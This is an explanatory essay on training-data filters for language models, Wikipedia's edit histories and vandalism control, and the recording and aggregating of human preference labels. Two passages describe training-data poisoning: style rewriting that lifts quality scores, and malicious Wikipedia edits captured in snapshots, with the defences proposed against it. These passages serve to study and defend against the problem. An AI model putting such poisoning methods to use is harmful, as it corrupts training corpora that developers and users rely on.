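The formula for the score explains this. Pages of a kind that is common in the crawl lose points, and some documents in the reference set resemble those pages. When the researchers divided one reference set into ten groups by score, stricter filtering improved the models' predictions for the top group and made those for the bottom group much worse. In effect, the filter also selects against the parts of the reference set that look like ordinary web pages. If this also happens with Wikipedia, which the researchers did not test,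 the filtered corpus would contain less text like Wikipedia's articles on pop singers and football clubs than the developer might expect.

That seems to be an advantage for test scores. Nait Saada and colleagues tried a rival method that aims to match the reference set as a whole. When they used OpenOrca, a collection of instruction data, as the reference, the method produced models that predicted OpenOrca better but did worse on ARC-Easy. They conclude that the main benefit of a classifier is "removing bad data at scale". On this view, it matters less whether the reference set is a perfect model of good writing, as long as it differs from spam and boilerplate in the right ways.

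They also used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the crawl and treated the result as a new reference set, large enough to train a model on directly. That model scored 50.1%. They then trained a second classifier with this set as its examples, kept the top 1% of what it selected, and trained a model on that, which scored 53.8%. The filtered text therefore beat the reference set it was supposed to imitate. But this reference set was itself filtered web text, so the experiment does not show that a filtered crawl is better than text people have carefully edited.

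The researchers also asked whether the scores measure quality. They proposed a test in which one dataset is cleaner than another if training on it produces better predictions even for the dirtier one. When they scrambled the words in different shares of the documents, datasets with less scrambling mostly passed this test against datasets with more, although the dataset with no scrambling was an exception. High-scoring pages did not consistently pass it against lower-scoring ones. Nait Saada and colleagues think the classifier's scores are closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject.

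### Rewriting pages in Wikipedia's style

If a classifier responds to style, changing only the style of a page should change its score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this on 100,000 random web pages. They had a language model rewrite each page in the style of a Wikipedia article, telling it to keep the information and change only the presentation. Then they scored both versions with three classifiers that rate how educational a page is, from 0 to 5.

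All three classifiers gave the rewritten pages higher scores. The average rose from 1.19 to 1.49 for FineWeb-Edu, the classifier behind a widely used open dataset, and from about 1.2 to 1.6 for NemoCurator Mixtral and NemoCurator Nemotron. A developer who keeps pages with a score of at least 3 would have rejected most of the pages either way, but rewriting raised some of them to that threshold. In the detailed results, the share was just over 7% for NemoCurator Mixtral, 6% for FineWeb-Edu and 5% for NemoCurator Nemotron. The paper's abstract gives the figure of about 7% for FineWeb-Edu instead, so the ranking of the three is less certain than the range of about 5% to 7%.

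These classifiers learned to imitate the scores that large language models had given web pages for educational value, and none used Wikipedia as its reference set. An apparent preference for Wikipedia's style can therefore persist after a developer stops using Wikipedia as the example. In a further test of FineWeb-Edu, the average score rose in all 26 subject areas that the researchers examined.

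Some of the increase may be justified, because a rewritten page may be clearer and better organised, which could make it more useful for training even if it contains no new information. The rewriting model may also have added or lost details, and nobody checked 100,000 pages by hand. But a page that gave the wrong date for the battle would still be wrong after rewriting, and it would be more likely to enter the corpus. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that someone trying to plant text in a training corpus could exploit this.

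They also asked master's students to rate 100 of the documents using the same written criteria as the language model, with three students rating each document. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. This suggests that part of the problem lies in the machine-made labels used to train the classifiers. But the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

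### Whose pages the filters remove

Filtering for certain styles and subjects also favors the people who write in them. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the GPT-3 classifier from its published description and applied it to 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Schools in richer, more urban and more educated areas tended to score higher, but each effect was modest. With other factors held constant, a doubling of local house prices was associated with a rise of one percentage point in a school's average score. All the factors together explained only about 14% of the variation between schools.

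The students' topics had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about five points lower. These differences are unsurprising in a classifier trained on encyclopedia articles, books and popular web pages, but writing about food rather than politics does not make an article worse.

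*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied a much broader range of writers. The researchers collected 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page, used these pages to work out who ran each site, and then applied ten filters to another page from the same site. They compared the filters by looking at whose pages would remain if a developer kept only the top 10%, and whose would be lost if the developer removed only the bottom 10%.

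A classifier trained on Wikipedia articles placed 33% of the pages by sopranos and 32% of those by conductors in the top tenth. In the milder test, it removed 21% of the pages by wedding planners and 20% of those by home inspectors and dental assistants. A classifier like Meta's, trained on pages that Wikipedia cites, favoured news correspondents and mayors and removed a quarter of the pages by quilters. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all the quality classifiers.

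Subject matter accounted for much of this, because a Wikipedia classifier gives high scores to pages on subjects that Wikipedia covers well. A developer who treats the score as a measure of quality may therefore be selecting topics without realising it. Lucy and colleagues had expected the filters to keep polished company websites more often than personal ones. Most filters did the opposite, even within the same subject, so the hobbyist would not be at a disadvantage just because she works alone. Company pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

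One filter meant to keep only English text removed pages connected with East Asia 2.4 times as often as pages connected with northern Europe. This happened partly because some pages mixed languages and partly because the software misidentified English text that contained unfamiliar names.

Lucy and colleagues point out that being left out is not always a harm, since some people would rather keep their writing out of AI models. But the people who run these websites don't choose whether the filters leave them out.

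### Resembling checked text and having been checked

Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether the GPT-3 classifier could separate reliable news from unreliable news. They scored about 9,900 articles from outlets that fact-checkers rated highly and 7,700 from outlets with poor ratings, and found no statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores (*p* = 0.085). With so many articles, even a fairly small difference should have shown up, though the result does not prove that the scores were identical. The ratings were for outlets, so some articles from the poorly rated ones will have been accurate, but a Wikipedia editor would still treat the two groups of outlets very differently.

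The classifier gives an article on a battle almost the same score whether the date is 1644 or 1645, because the two versions read the same. If the Wikipedia article is trustworthy, it is because someone checked the cited book or an editor who knew the subject noticed a mistake. The classifier is trained only on the finished text, so it learns the style that usually accompanies this work. Anyone can write in that style without checking the facts, and language models now do so easily.

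Developers are not building an encyclopedia, so when they choose between two filters, they can for the most part pick the one that produces the model with better benchmark results, whether or not anyone checked the selected pages. This standard also counts against Wikipedia as a reference set, since the DCLM results favour instruction data and Reddit posts.

But a benchmark measures only what it tests. Of the reference sets that Nait Saada and colleagues tried, ARC-Easy itself led to the best scores on ARC-Easy, a test of school science. A filter can therefore raise scores by selecting text that suits the test. This need not involve leaked answers, since scores did not fall when Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with two of their tests. A better score on school science is weak evidence that the model has the right date for an obscure battle. If the filter lets in a well-written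 page with the wrong date, no benchmark score is likely to change.

The benchmark gains may also shrink as developers use more computing power. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better with the whole sample if they trained on it for long enough. The larger models could even learn something from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

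Mohri and colleagues project that, for all of Common Crawl, training on unfiltered text would beat using the leading rule-based filter at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite, so filters will remain useful for some time. Their projection rests on much smaller experiments, and they measured how well the models predicted other text, not whether the models' answers were true.

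This and the work of Nait Saada and colleagues suggest that classifiers mainly remove a kind of bad text that does less harm as models get larger. Mohri and colleagues expect the real harm to come from false text that looks like good text. A model of any size will learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if the claim appears often enough in its training data. Classifiers based on resemblance are also least able to remove false text of this kind.

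Such text may be rare. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four academic subjects and had a language model judge them. Pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by more than ten to one. But thousands of people have written about these textbook subjects. There may be only three pages on the web about a minor battle, and if two copied a wrong date from the third, the training data won't contain the right one.

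To catch that error, a developer would need information from outside the page, such as who published it or what date other sources give. Wikipedia's editors have recorded some of this in their list of perennial sources, which a developer could use to exclude publishers the editors have rejected. But the list includes only sources that editors keep arguing about, so it leaves out almost all of the web, including the hobbyist's page.

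## Edit histories and the removal of bad contributions

Wikipedia keeps an edit history for every article, listing its past versions in order. This record is not available to a filter trained on finished text. According to Wikipedia's *Help:Page history*, each entry gives the date and time of the edit, the editor's username or IP address, and a short summary if the editor wrote one. The software can also display the difference between any two versions. The history includes the reason for an edit only if the editor chose to explain it.

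### What editors do with a history

Suppose an article dates a battle to 1645, but the cited book says 1644. An editor can search the article's history for the edit that changed the date. If that edit also changed the number of dead, she knows to check that figure too. She can also look at the account's other edits from that week.

Undoing a bad edit takes a few seconds because the software keeps the earlier text. This largely meets Benkler's condition that a project must be able to protect itself with little effort, since repairing the damage often takes less work than causing it. Reverting is harder once other people have built on the bad edit, because the editor then has to remove one change and keep the later ones.

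The software also lists everything an account has done, so editors can judge a stranger by her past work. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied hoaxes, which are articles about invented people, places or events. Established users with many earlier edits had written most of the legitimate articles, while hoaxes tended to come from people who had registered for the purpose.

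The same study shows how much this background helps. People saw a hoax next to a real article and could not search the web or follow links. They picked out the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and tended to trust whichever article was well formatted. Software that also used the creator's past edits and the number of other articles mentioning the subject was right 86% of the time.

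Judging people by their record disadvantages newcomers, who have none. In *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023) cite evidence that ORES, the older scoring service, was biased against new and unregistered users. They trained a version of their own model only on edits by unregistered users, so it could not learn to treat the lack of an account as a warning sign.

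### Filters, bots, patrollers and watchlists

English Wikipedia receives about 142,000 edits a day (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019, *ORES*). Filters can act on an edit while the editor is trying to save it, so some attempted edits never go live. Wikimedia's task tracker lists a completed request to let these filters use a model's estimate of how likely an edit is to be reverted (*Provide AbuseFilter condition for revertrisk threshold*).

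Bots and patrollers check edits soon after they go live. People who have the article on their watchlists may not see the change until hours or days later, but they are more likely to know the subject. A wrong date that looks plausible will usually remain until one of them, or a reader who owns the cited book, notices it.

Trokhymovych and colleagues built a model to improve on ORES. It estimates the probability that someone will revert an edit. It uses a language model to assess the text that the editor inserted, removed or changed, and combines the result with other information, such as the change in the page's length. It is trained on past reverts, which are imperfect labels because people also revert good edits. Bots and patrollers can use the same scores. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), which describes a similar model for Wikimedia's database Wikidata, suggests using the scores to rank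 edits for patrollers to review, and reverting automatically only at a stricter threshold.

Halfaker and Geiger estimate that reviewing a day's edits would take 483 hours. Once a model has cleared 90% of the edits, 24 volunteers could review the rest in two hours each. The true workload may be larger, since Trokhymovych and colleagues report around 16 page edits a second, or about 1.4 million a day, nearly five times the number behind the estimate. The two counts probably include different kinds of edit. The saving also depends on which edits the model clears. It will leave most obscenities for volunteers to check, but it could easily clear a change from 1644 to 1645.

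In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013) linked Wikipedia's stricter quality control, and the software that editors used to reject contributions quickly, to a fall in the share of newcomers who stayed. Many newcomers had their edits reverted and received a standard warning message, whereas earlier newcomers had dealt with a person. A developer who drops annotators because of an automatic score could lose good ones in the same way.

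### When the main bot stopped

ClueBot NG, one of the busiest anti-vandalism bots on English Wikipedia, broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, treated the breakdowns as a natural experiment. The time it took to revert edits almost doubled. Editors at first reverted a smaller share of the edits made during the breakdowns but eventually caught up. *WikiSym 2013 retrospective* (2013), in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, adds that most of the automatic reverts came within a minute of the edit and that no other tool took over these quick reverts.

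So people could do the bot's work, but only slowly. The breakdowns do not show what would happen if the bot stopped for good. Volunteers can put in extra hours for a few weeks, or let a backlog build up and clear it later, but they might not keep that up for years. The bot also handled the kind of damage that people find easiest to recognise, so we can learn little from its absence about how long a careful lie would last.

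### Hoaxes that got past the patrol

Kumar and colleagues measured how long hoaxes went unflagged on English Wikipedia, using 21,218 articles that editors had flagged as hoaxes and deleted after discussion. They counted from when a trusted editor first checked the new article, a step called patrolling, to when someone flagged it as a hoax. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour, 92% within a day and 96% within a month. About 1% lasted more than a year.

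A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. The longer it had survived, the better its chances of surviving further. One likely reason is that editors set out to check a new article only when they patrol it, so a hoax that gets past them stays until someone has a reason to doubt it. An elaborate article on an invented war, the "Bicholim conflict", held Wikipedia's "good article" status for about five years, until editors exposed it in 2012.

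These figures cover only the hoaxes editors found, so the true survival times must be longer. They also leave out false statements in otherwise accurate articles, which are much harder to count because editors have no standard way to tag them.

### How much is wrong at any moment

A hospital that admits ten patients a day, each of whom stays four days on average, will have about 40 patients at any time. The same rule, which queueing theorists call Little's law, applies to bad edits:

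share of articles damaged ≈ bad edits per article per day × mean survival time in days

Take some invented numbers. Each article receives one bad edit every 200 days. Editors undo 99% of these edits in 10 minutes, but the other 1% last 400 days. Over 20,000 days, an article will receive 100 bad edits. Ninety-nine of them last 10 minutes each, which adds up to 16.5 hours, and the remaining one lasts 400 days. The article is therefore damaged for about 401 days out of 20,000, or 2% of the time. The mean survival time is about four days, although the median is 10 minutes. (The formula counts an article twice if two bad edits overlap, but at these rates that seldom happens.)

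Editors can therefore fix nearly all vandalism within minutes while one article in fifty is wrong. If the quick reverts took 20 minutes instead of 10, the share of damaged articles would rise only from 2.003% to 2.007%. Fixing the slowest 1% of vandalism in half the time would cut that share to about 1%. A bot like ClueBot NG spares readers a great deal of obscenity, but on these numbers it would hardly change the share of articles that are wrong at a given moment.

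Real survival times are lopsided too. Even if editors flagged every hoax as early as the reported percentages allow, hoaxes would survive for more than four days on average. For edits in general, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports that half of the reverts on English Wikipedia came within five minutes and 90% within a day, while the average was 2.5 hours. The slowest tenth must account for nearly all of that average. The researchers identified reverts from the wording of edit comments, so their data include ordinary disagreements as well as vandalism and omit bad edits that nobody noticed.

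### Snapshots used for training

When a developer trains on a snapshot of Wikipedia, the share of damaged articles matters more than the median time to a revert. With the invented numbers, a snapshot of a million articles would contain about 20,000 damaged ones. Only about 34 would contain an edit that editors undo within ten minutes. The rest would contain errors that had already been there for months or would stay for months.

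Carlini and colleagues showed that a snapshot of Wikipedia can preserve a malicious edit even if editors soon revert it on the live site. They told Wikimedia about the problem before publishing and proposed two defences. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a longer period, which would make a short-lived edit less likely to get in. It could also delay releasing each snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. By their figures, extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

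Both defences depend on somebody noticing the edit, so they give less protection to articles that few people watch and to small language editions. Waiting a day would also catch almost none of the errors that last 400 days.

Developers can use an article's edit history to decide which version to take. Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies Wikipedia's content to companies, sends the text with details of the latest edit, such as the editor's comment and total number of edits. *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert*, a post on its site, describes adding a count of the notes editors have left in the article, including requests for a citation, and an estimate of the risk that the edit will be reverted. Developers can use this estimate to decide whether to accept the new version or wait for the next one.

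Wikimedia Enterprise's help page, *What are Credibility Signals*, warns that signals such as the risk score are not judgements of good and bad edits. In the company's own example, an editor with more than 1,600 edits tried to simplify one table cell in the article on the 2024 Olympics, and the model estimated a 72% chance of a revert.

Wikimedia Enterprise argues that an edit becomes trustworthy only after several further revisions, because a single edit proves little, even when it comes from the best editor. A developer could therefore leave out recent text. But old errors have also survived many revisions. A rule that admitted only articles more than a month past their first check would have kept out the 96% of known hoaxes that editors flagged within a month, but it would have let in the hoax article on the Bicholim conflict for years.

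### An edit history for preference labels

A developer could keep a similar history for preference labels. Each entry would need to hold:

- the prompt and the exact text of both answers
- a lasting identifier for the annotator, which need not be her name
- the date, and the version of the guidelines in force
- her choice, with a sentence on why she made it
- any later change to the label, with who made it and why
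- the reward models trained on the label

The guideline version is easy to overlook. Suppose the developer tells annotators in March to prefer short answers and withdraws the instruction in June. An April label favouring a short answer was correct when the annotator made it, but a reviewer in July who doesn't know which version applied might blame carelessness and lower the annotator's rating.

With such a record, the developer could remove every label by an annotator who had clicked at random, or find all the labels made under a badly worded guideline. Tracing a fault to its origin would be harder than on Wikipedia, where an editor can see a wrong date in an article and search the history for the edit that added it. A reward model's bias toward long answers may come from thousands of labels, each of them defensible. The developer could also judge annotators by how many of their labels reviewers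 later overturned. This is fair when the labels concern facts such as the date of a battle, but for poems a high number may only mean that the annotator and the reviewers like different poetry.

Even with a detailed edit history, someone has to notice a mistake before it can be corrected. On Wikipedia, readers keep coming across the text, and some of them correct it. Few people have any reason to look at a preference label once it is in the dataset, so bad labels stay there. The developer would have to pay people to do the work of Wikipedia's patrollers, perhaps by rechecking the labels to which a model assigns the lowest probability.

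### What researchers report about their labels

Published research has often left out even basic facts about labelling. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, examined 200 papers from 2013 to 2018 that applied machine learning in fields from medicine to the humanities. Of the 141 that presented a new classifier, 103 appeared to use labels made by people. In 39 of those, the team had to infer this because the paper did not state it. More than half of the 103 papers relied entirely on labels from somebody else's dataset, so readers would have to look elsewhere to learn how people had made them.

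An earlier study using the same method looked at papers that trained models on Twitter data. Of the papers that used new human labels, about 75% gave some information on who the labellers were, 55% said how many there were and 11% released the dataset. None reported how much crowd workers earned. These papers are older than today's chatbots and most concern small classifiers, so they are weak evidence about what AI companies record internally, though outsiders can check only what a developer publishes.

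Geiger and colleagues documented their own labels much better. At least four people labelled each paper independently before the team settled on final answers. The published data contain both the first labels and the final ones, so anyone can see where the team changed its mind. On average, all the labellers had initially agreed on only 48% of the answers, and most disagreements arose because someone had missed a detail in a long paper. A reader with only the final labels could not have known that the task was so easy to get wrong.

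Researchers have also proposed standard documents that accompany a dataset and describe it as a whole, such as "datasheets" and "data statements". A datasheet might state that 40 contractors made the labels in May, but a reader would need a history of individual labels to learn that a reviewer reversed 300 of them in June.

Version numbers, like those of the Dolma corpus, identify which release a developer used. Some datasets also come with hashes, short fingerprints that software computes from each file, so that users can confirm their copy is identical to the original. Hashes are particularly useful for image datasets that consist of links to other people's websites. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues rechecked one such dataset that they had first downloaded in 2018. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A website's owner may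 only have resized an image, and users cannot tell from a hash whether an image was resized or replaced. Wikipedia's edit history keeps both the old and new versions of a page, so readers can see what changed.

### Why deleting a label does not change the model

Wikipedia can undo an edit because it stores the previous version. In model training, by contrast, each label slightly shifts a very large number of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and each later shift builds on the earlier ones. No separate part of the trained model corresponds to a given label, and deleting the label from the dataset does not change the weights.

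Suppose four annotators compare two answers and three choose A. The reward model fits these labels best when it predicts a 75% chance that a person would prefer A, which means scoring A about 1.10 points higher. The developer then discovers that one of the three pressed the wrong button and deletes her label. Two of the remaining three labels favour A, so the best-fitting lead is now 0.69 points. The reward model will keep giving A a lead of 1.10 until the developer retrains it.

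Even then, only the reward model is fixed. The language model has already trained on the old scores. The developer can return to a copy saved before that stage and repeat the training with the corrected reward model, but this takes computing time and discards anything else the model has learned since. Other models may also have trained on the language model's answers.

One wrong label among thousands will rarely justify all this, so it makes sense to save corrections for the next release. A bad batch is more serious. If the developer has recorded which labels went into each model, she can at least work out which models to retrain, or test them for the mistake the batch would have caused.

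## Settling disagreements by discussion or by counting labels

A reviewer who overturns a preference label may be correcting a mistake, or she may simply disagree with the first annotator. What the developer should do depends on why the two labels differ. There are four common reasons:

- A slip: one person clicked the wrong button, misread the text or did not know a relevant fact.
- An unclear rule: two careful people can read the guidelines in different ways.
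- An ambiguous case: the rule is clear, but nobody has enough information to say how it applies.
- A difference of values: both people understand the rule and the case, and want different things from an answer.

A second look will catch many careless mistakes. If a rule is unclear, the developer has to rewrite it, which should also improve later labels. An ambiguous case is best labelled as uncertain. When labellers disagree because their values differ, there is no mistake to correct, so the developer has to either choose whose preference the model will follow or find a way to keep both.

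These causes are easy to confuse. Volunteers used Wikilabels, the older tool for labelling Wikipedia edits, to record whether each edit damaged the article and whether the editor had acted in good faith. In a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, a developer reported 203 edits in a 2015 dataset that were labelled as harmless but made in bad faith, a combination that "should be impossible". The developers replaced the form's yes/no buttons with ones that spelled out the answers, since a volunteer could easily press "no" to the wrong question. But according to a related task, the software had been treating a missing answer about good faith as "false", so some of these labels may not have reflected any volunteer's judgment.

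### How Wikipedia's editors settle an argument

When a talk page argument stalls, two editors can ask for a third opinion, which neither has to accept, or anyone can open a request for comment. MIT CSAIL's *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved* explains how these requests work. An editor states the question and invites the wider community to discuss it. An uninvolved editor, usually an experienced one, may then close the discussion by summarizing the outcome. A bot removes the notice after 30 days, whether or not anyone has closed the discussion.

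Many requests for comment never reach an outcome. In *rfc.sql*, Im and three colleagues (2018) published a dataset of 7,316 requests on English Wikipedia. They found that editors had formally closed about 57% of the requests made between 2011 and 2017. In roughly another 10%, the participants agreed so clearly that nobody needed to write a summary. The remaining third went stale, meaning the notice was removed with the question still open. The Arbitration Committee could not have settled most of these, since it rules only on conduct.

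The researchers also interviewed ten of the editors who close requests most often. Some requests failed because the opening statement was unclear or deliberately slanted. Others turned into long quarrels that no outsider wanted to read, or concerned subjects so obscure that hardly anyone took part. Closing a difficult discussion takes a lot of work, and too few volunteers want to do it.

The researchers' software predicted after a week whether a request would be resolved, using more than 60 features of the discussion, such as its length, the participants' experience and the amount of vulgar language. It was right 75% of the time. This is a modest result, since a program that always predicted success would have been right about 67% of the time on the full set of requests.

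A developer could avoid some of these failures by paying someone to write neutral questions and someone else to close the discussions. Paying participants would also bring people to discussions of obscure topics, although it would not give them knowledge of those topics.

Wikipedia also uses this procedure sparingly. *Requests for comment/FAQ* estimates that editors opened about two requests a day in 2024, down from three before 2021, and that a typical request attracts five to 20 people. At two a day, there is roughly one request for every 70,000 edits. Editors settle far more disagreements on talk pages, or by reverting an edit whose author does not come back. Discussing every preference label would therefore go well beyond what Wikipedia does.

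### Combining the labels of people who never meet

Paid annotators usually work alone, and the developer combines their labels afterwards. Wikipedia editors reach consensus through argument, but in the documentation of Labelbox, a company that sells labelling software, "consensus" is a score that measures how far annotators' labels agree. A reviewer can select a "consensus winner" from among the labels without anyone having discussed them.

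The simplest way to combine labels is a majority vote. Suppose three annotators each choose the right answer 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority will be right 89.6% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least two of them make a mistake on the same item. Voting is an easy and effective way to correct independent mistakes, but it doesn't correct mistakes that all three annotators make because they followed the same badly worded guideline.

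Statistical models improve on this by giving more weight to annotators who seem more accurate. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The two weaker annotators choose answer A and the stronger one chooses B. A majority vote gives A. But if both answers were equally likely to begin with, the probabilities of getting these three labels are

if B is right: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144
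if A is right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

so B is four times as likely as A. The difficulty is that the developer rarely knows how accurate people are and has to estimate it, often from how frequently each annotator agrees with the others. The annotator who grew up in the village with the unusual festival would then look unreliable because she alone knows how the villagers celebrate it. And if the question is which of two poems is better, it is unclear what her accuracy would even mean.

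Annotators often disagree about which of two AI answers is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the annotators who made the training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A separate group, who had produced none of the training data, agreed about 77% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time.

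Very different situations could produce an agreement rate of 73%. If people split 84 to 16 over every pair of answers, two randomly chosen annotators would agree on about 73% of pairs (0.84² + 0.16²). They would also agree on 73% if everyone preferred the same answer in 46% of pairs and people were evenly divided over the rest. Collecting more labels would reveal a clear favourite for every pair in the first situation, but for only 46% of pairs in the second.

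More recent work suggests that slips explain only part of the disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced disagreements in preference data to vague requests, differences over answer style and when a chatbot should refuse, and annotators' errors. Most did not fit the usual assumption that disagreement is random noise. The researchers also found that standard reward models could not distinguish answers that everyone preferred from those that only a majority preferred.

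Some of the disagreement must also come from preferences too weak to last three days, like many in the small experiment on repeated judgements. Where nobody holds a firm opinion, neither voting nor discussion can reveal one.

### Twelve editors and 757 edits

Wikibench lets people who label data talk to each other. Kuo and colleagues began by interviewing eight Wikipedia editors who had used, built or labelled data for AI tools. The editors complained that Wikilabels, a labelling tool, took them to a separate website, gave each edit to only one person and showed people only their own labels. One editor thought a better tool should capture the judgements that editors already make while patrolling, like a waterwheel placed in a river.

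Wikibench therefore adds a form to the page on which patrollers compare the old and new versions of an article. The patroller says whether the edit is damaging and whether its author acted in good faith, can mark either label as low-confidence, and can add a note. The first person's label also becomes the shared "primary" label, which anybody can then change. When someone changes it, the software notifies the people who had already labelled the edit. If a new individual label differs from the primary one, a message encourages the patroller to discuss the disagreement. Each edit has a talk page, and a public table lists all the edits so people can look for those with few labels or much disagreement. The software never sets the primary label by majority, because Wikipedia's policy is that a poll does not replace discussion.

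Twelve editors used Wikibench on English Wikipedia for a week in 2023. The researchers asked each editor to submit at least ten labels and join at least three discussions on each of five days. They offered each editor $150 ($30 for an introductory session, $20 for each of the five days and $20 for a final interview), though some declined the money. Everyone exceeded the minimum of 50 labels, and half submitted more than 150.

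Together the editors labelled 757 edits. The primary labels marked 61% of them as damaging and 48% as made in bad faith. These shares are far higher than among ordinary edits, and the participants attached a warning to the data saying so. Of the edits added while all 12 participants were active, 79% received labels from at least two people. The share fell to 57% over the whole study because some edits were added after participants had begun to leave. A system that relies on a second volunteer to label each edit needs a steady supply of volunteers.

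Some discussions corrected mistakes. An editor saw nothing wrong with adding a picture of a Southeast Asian coffee product until a participant in Singapore noted that it infringed the copyright in a company's logo. Three people who did not know this would have outvoted the Singapore participant on an ordinary labelling platform if she had been unable to explain her reason.

Another discussion revealed an unclear rule. Someone had added more links to a passage that was already about 80% links. One participant called this damaging because it made the text harder to read, while another agreed that there were too many links but did not think they damaged the article. Five people discussed the edit and realised that nobody had defined "damaging", so they took the question to the main talk page and rewrote the definition. A majority vote would have settled this edit but left the next annotator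 with the same problem. *Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream* (Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) describes another case in which a Wikipedia community worked out its shared concepts while helping to develop AI models.

### Testing the discussed labels

To find out whether Wikibench produced better labels than Wikilabels, Kuo and colleagues had the participants relabel 90 edits already labeled with the older tool. The new labels differed from the old ones for 33 edits. Of these, 27 differed on damage and 18 on good faith, with 12 differing on both.

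Without seeing either set of labels, five other editors then labelled the 33 edits and discussed them on ordinary Wikipedia pages for up to a week. Their decisions tended to match the Wikibench labels. Each question had only two possible answers, so a decision that matched one tool's label always differed from the other's.

This result supports Wikibench, but the test was small, and it gave Wikibench an advantage because the five editors reached their answers by discussion. The test therefore measured how well each tool predicted what other editors would decide after talking. That is a sensible standard for a community that makes decisions by discussion, but it does not show that the labels are more correct by any other standard.

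More importantly, the study compared one person working alone with several people who could talk. It did not test the method a developer would normally use, in which several people label separately and the majority label wins. The improvement may therefore have come from the discussion or from having more people look at each edit. The coffee example shows that discussion can help in a particular case, but finding out how often it helps would require a comparison with an equally large group of annotators who don't talk to each other.

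Discussion also takes time. The researchers offered the five editors $90 each for an estimated three hours of work. If all of them had accepted, the 33 edits would have taken 15 hours of editors' time and cost $450, or 27 minutes and almost $14 per edit. At that pace, the 33,242 comparisons behind GopherCite's reward model would have taken about 15,000 hours. Wikibench's field study was cheaper, at about $2.40 per edit if everyone had taken the full payment, but many of its edits had only one label and therefore no discussion. Kuo and colleagues also acknowledge that the ordinary pages the five editors used were slower to work with.

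### Measuring disagreement and doubt

Wikibench keeps the individual labels, so a developer can see which edits people disagreed on. To analyse the dataset, Kuo and colleagues counted each "damaging" label as −1 and each "not damaging" label as 1, and measured disagreement by the standard deviation, which is how widely numbers spread around their average. They measured doubt by the share of labels that people had marked as low-confidence.

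Suppose four editors label an edit. Three call it damaging and one does not, and only the dissenter marks her label as low-confidence. The average is (−1 − 1 − 1 + 1) / 4 = −0.5. Three of the labels lie 0.5 from the average and one lies 1.5 from it, so

disagreement = √((0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25) / 4) = √0.75 ≈ 0.87

and the share of low-confidence labels is one in four, or 25%. If all four had agreed, the disagreement would be 0. With two on each side it would be 1, the highest possible value.

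The public table in Wikibench uses a slightly different formula, which counts low-confidence labels as half. The dissenter's label becomes 0.5 instead of 1, and the disagreement falls to about 0.65. Editors looking for arguments to settle will therefore see this edit lower in the list than one with a confident dissenter. Oddly, the formula also gives a disagreement score above zero when two people both call an edit damaging but one of them is unsure.

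Kuo and colleagues suggest reading the two measures together. When people disagree and many are unsure, the edit is probably ambiguous. When they disagree and nearly all are confident, they are more likely to have different views of what makes an article better. In one such case, an edit split a link in two. Some participants considered it damaging because it broke a style guideline, while others thought it made the text easier to read and considered the guideline optional. When people agree but are unsure, the edit may be a borderline case that they happen to see the same way.

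This is a useful way to decide which labels deserve another look, but confidence is an imperfect guide to why annotators disagree. Someone who presses the wrong button does not know it, and two people who read a vague rule differently may each be certain that theirs is the only reading, so both cases would look like a difference of values. *Beyond Majority: Common Ground in Human and AI Decision Systems*, an MIT thesis, also argues for using the structure of disagreement instead of only averages or majorities, and it treats the validity of such measurements as something to be tested. The annotators' notes are a better test than their confidence marks. If one annotator writes "too many links" and another writes "too many links, but harmless", a reviewer can see that they noticed the same thing and understood the rule differently.

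### Why a revert is not a label

Developers can avoid paying for labels by using trace data, the records people leave in their ordinary activity. Wikipedia's millions of reverts could serve as labels for bad edits, but Kuo and colleagues warn that reverts and votes have mixed meanings. People revert edits that damage an article, edits they merely disagree with, and edits by someone they are quarrelling with. On Reddit, people may downvote a post that breaks no rule.

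ORES was trained on volunteers' labels, while Revert-Risk, the model Wikimedia was developing to replace it, was trained on past reverts. Revert-Risk did better in almost all situations in its developers' tests, which also used reverts. But ORES did better on Wikibench's data, where it had an 84% chance of ranking a random damaging edit above a random harmless one, compared with 79% for Revert-Risk.

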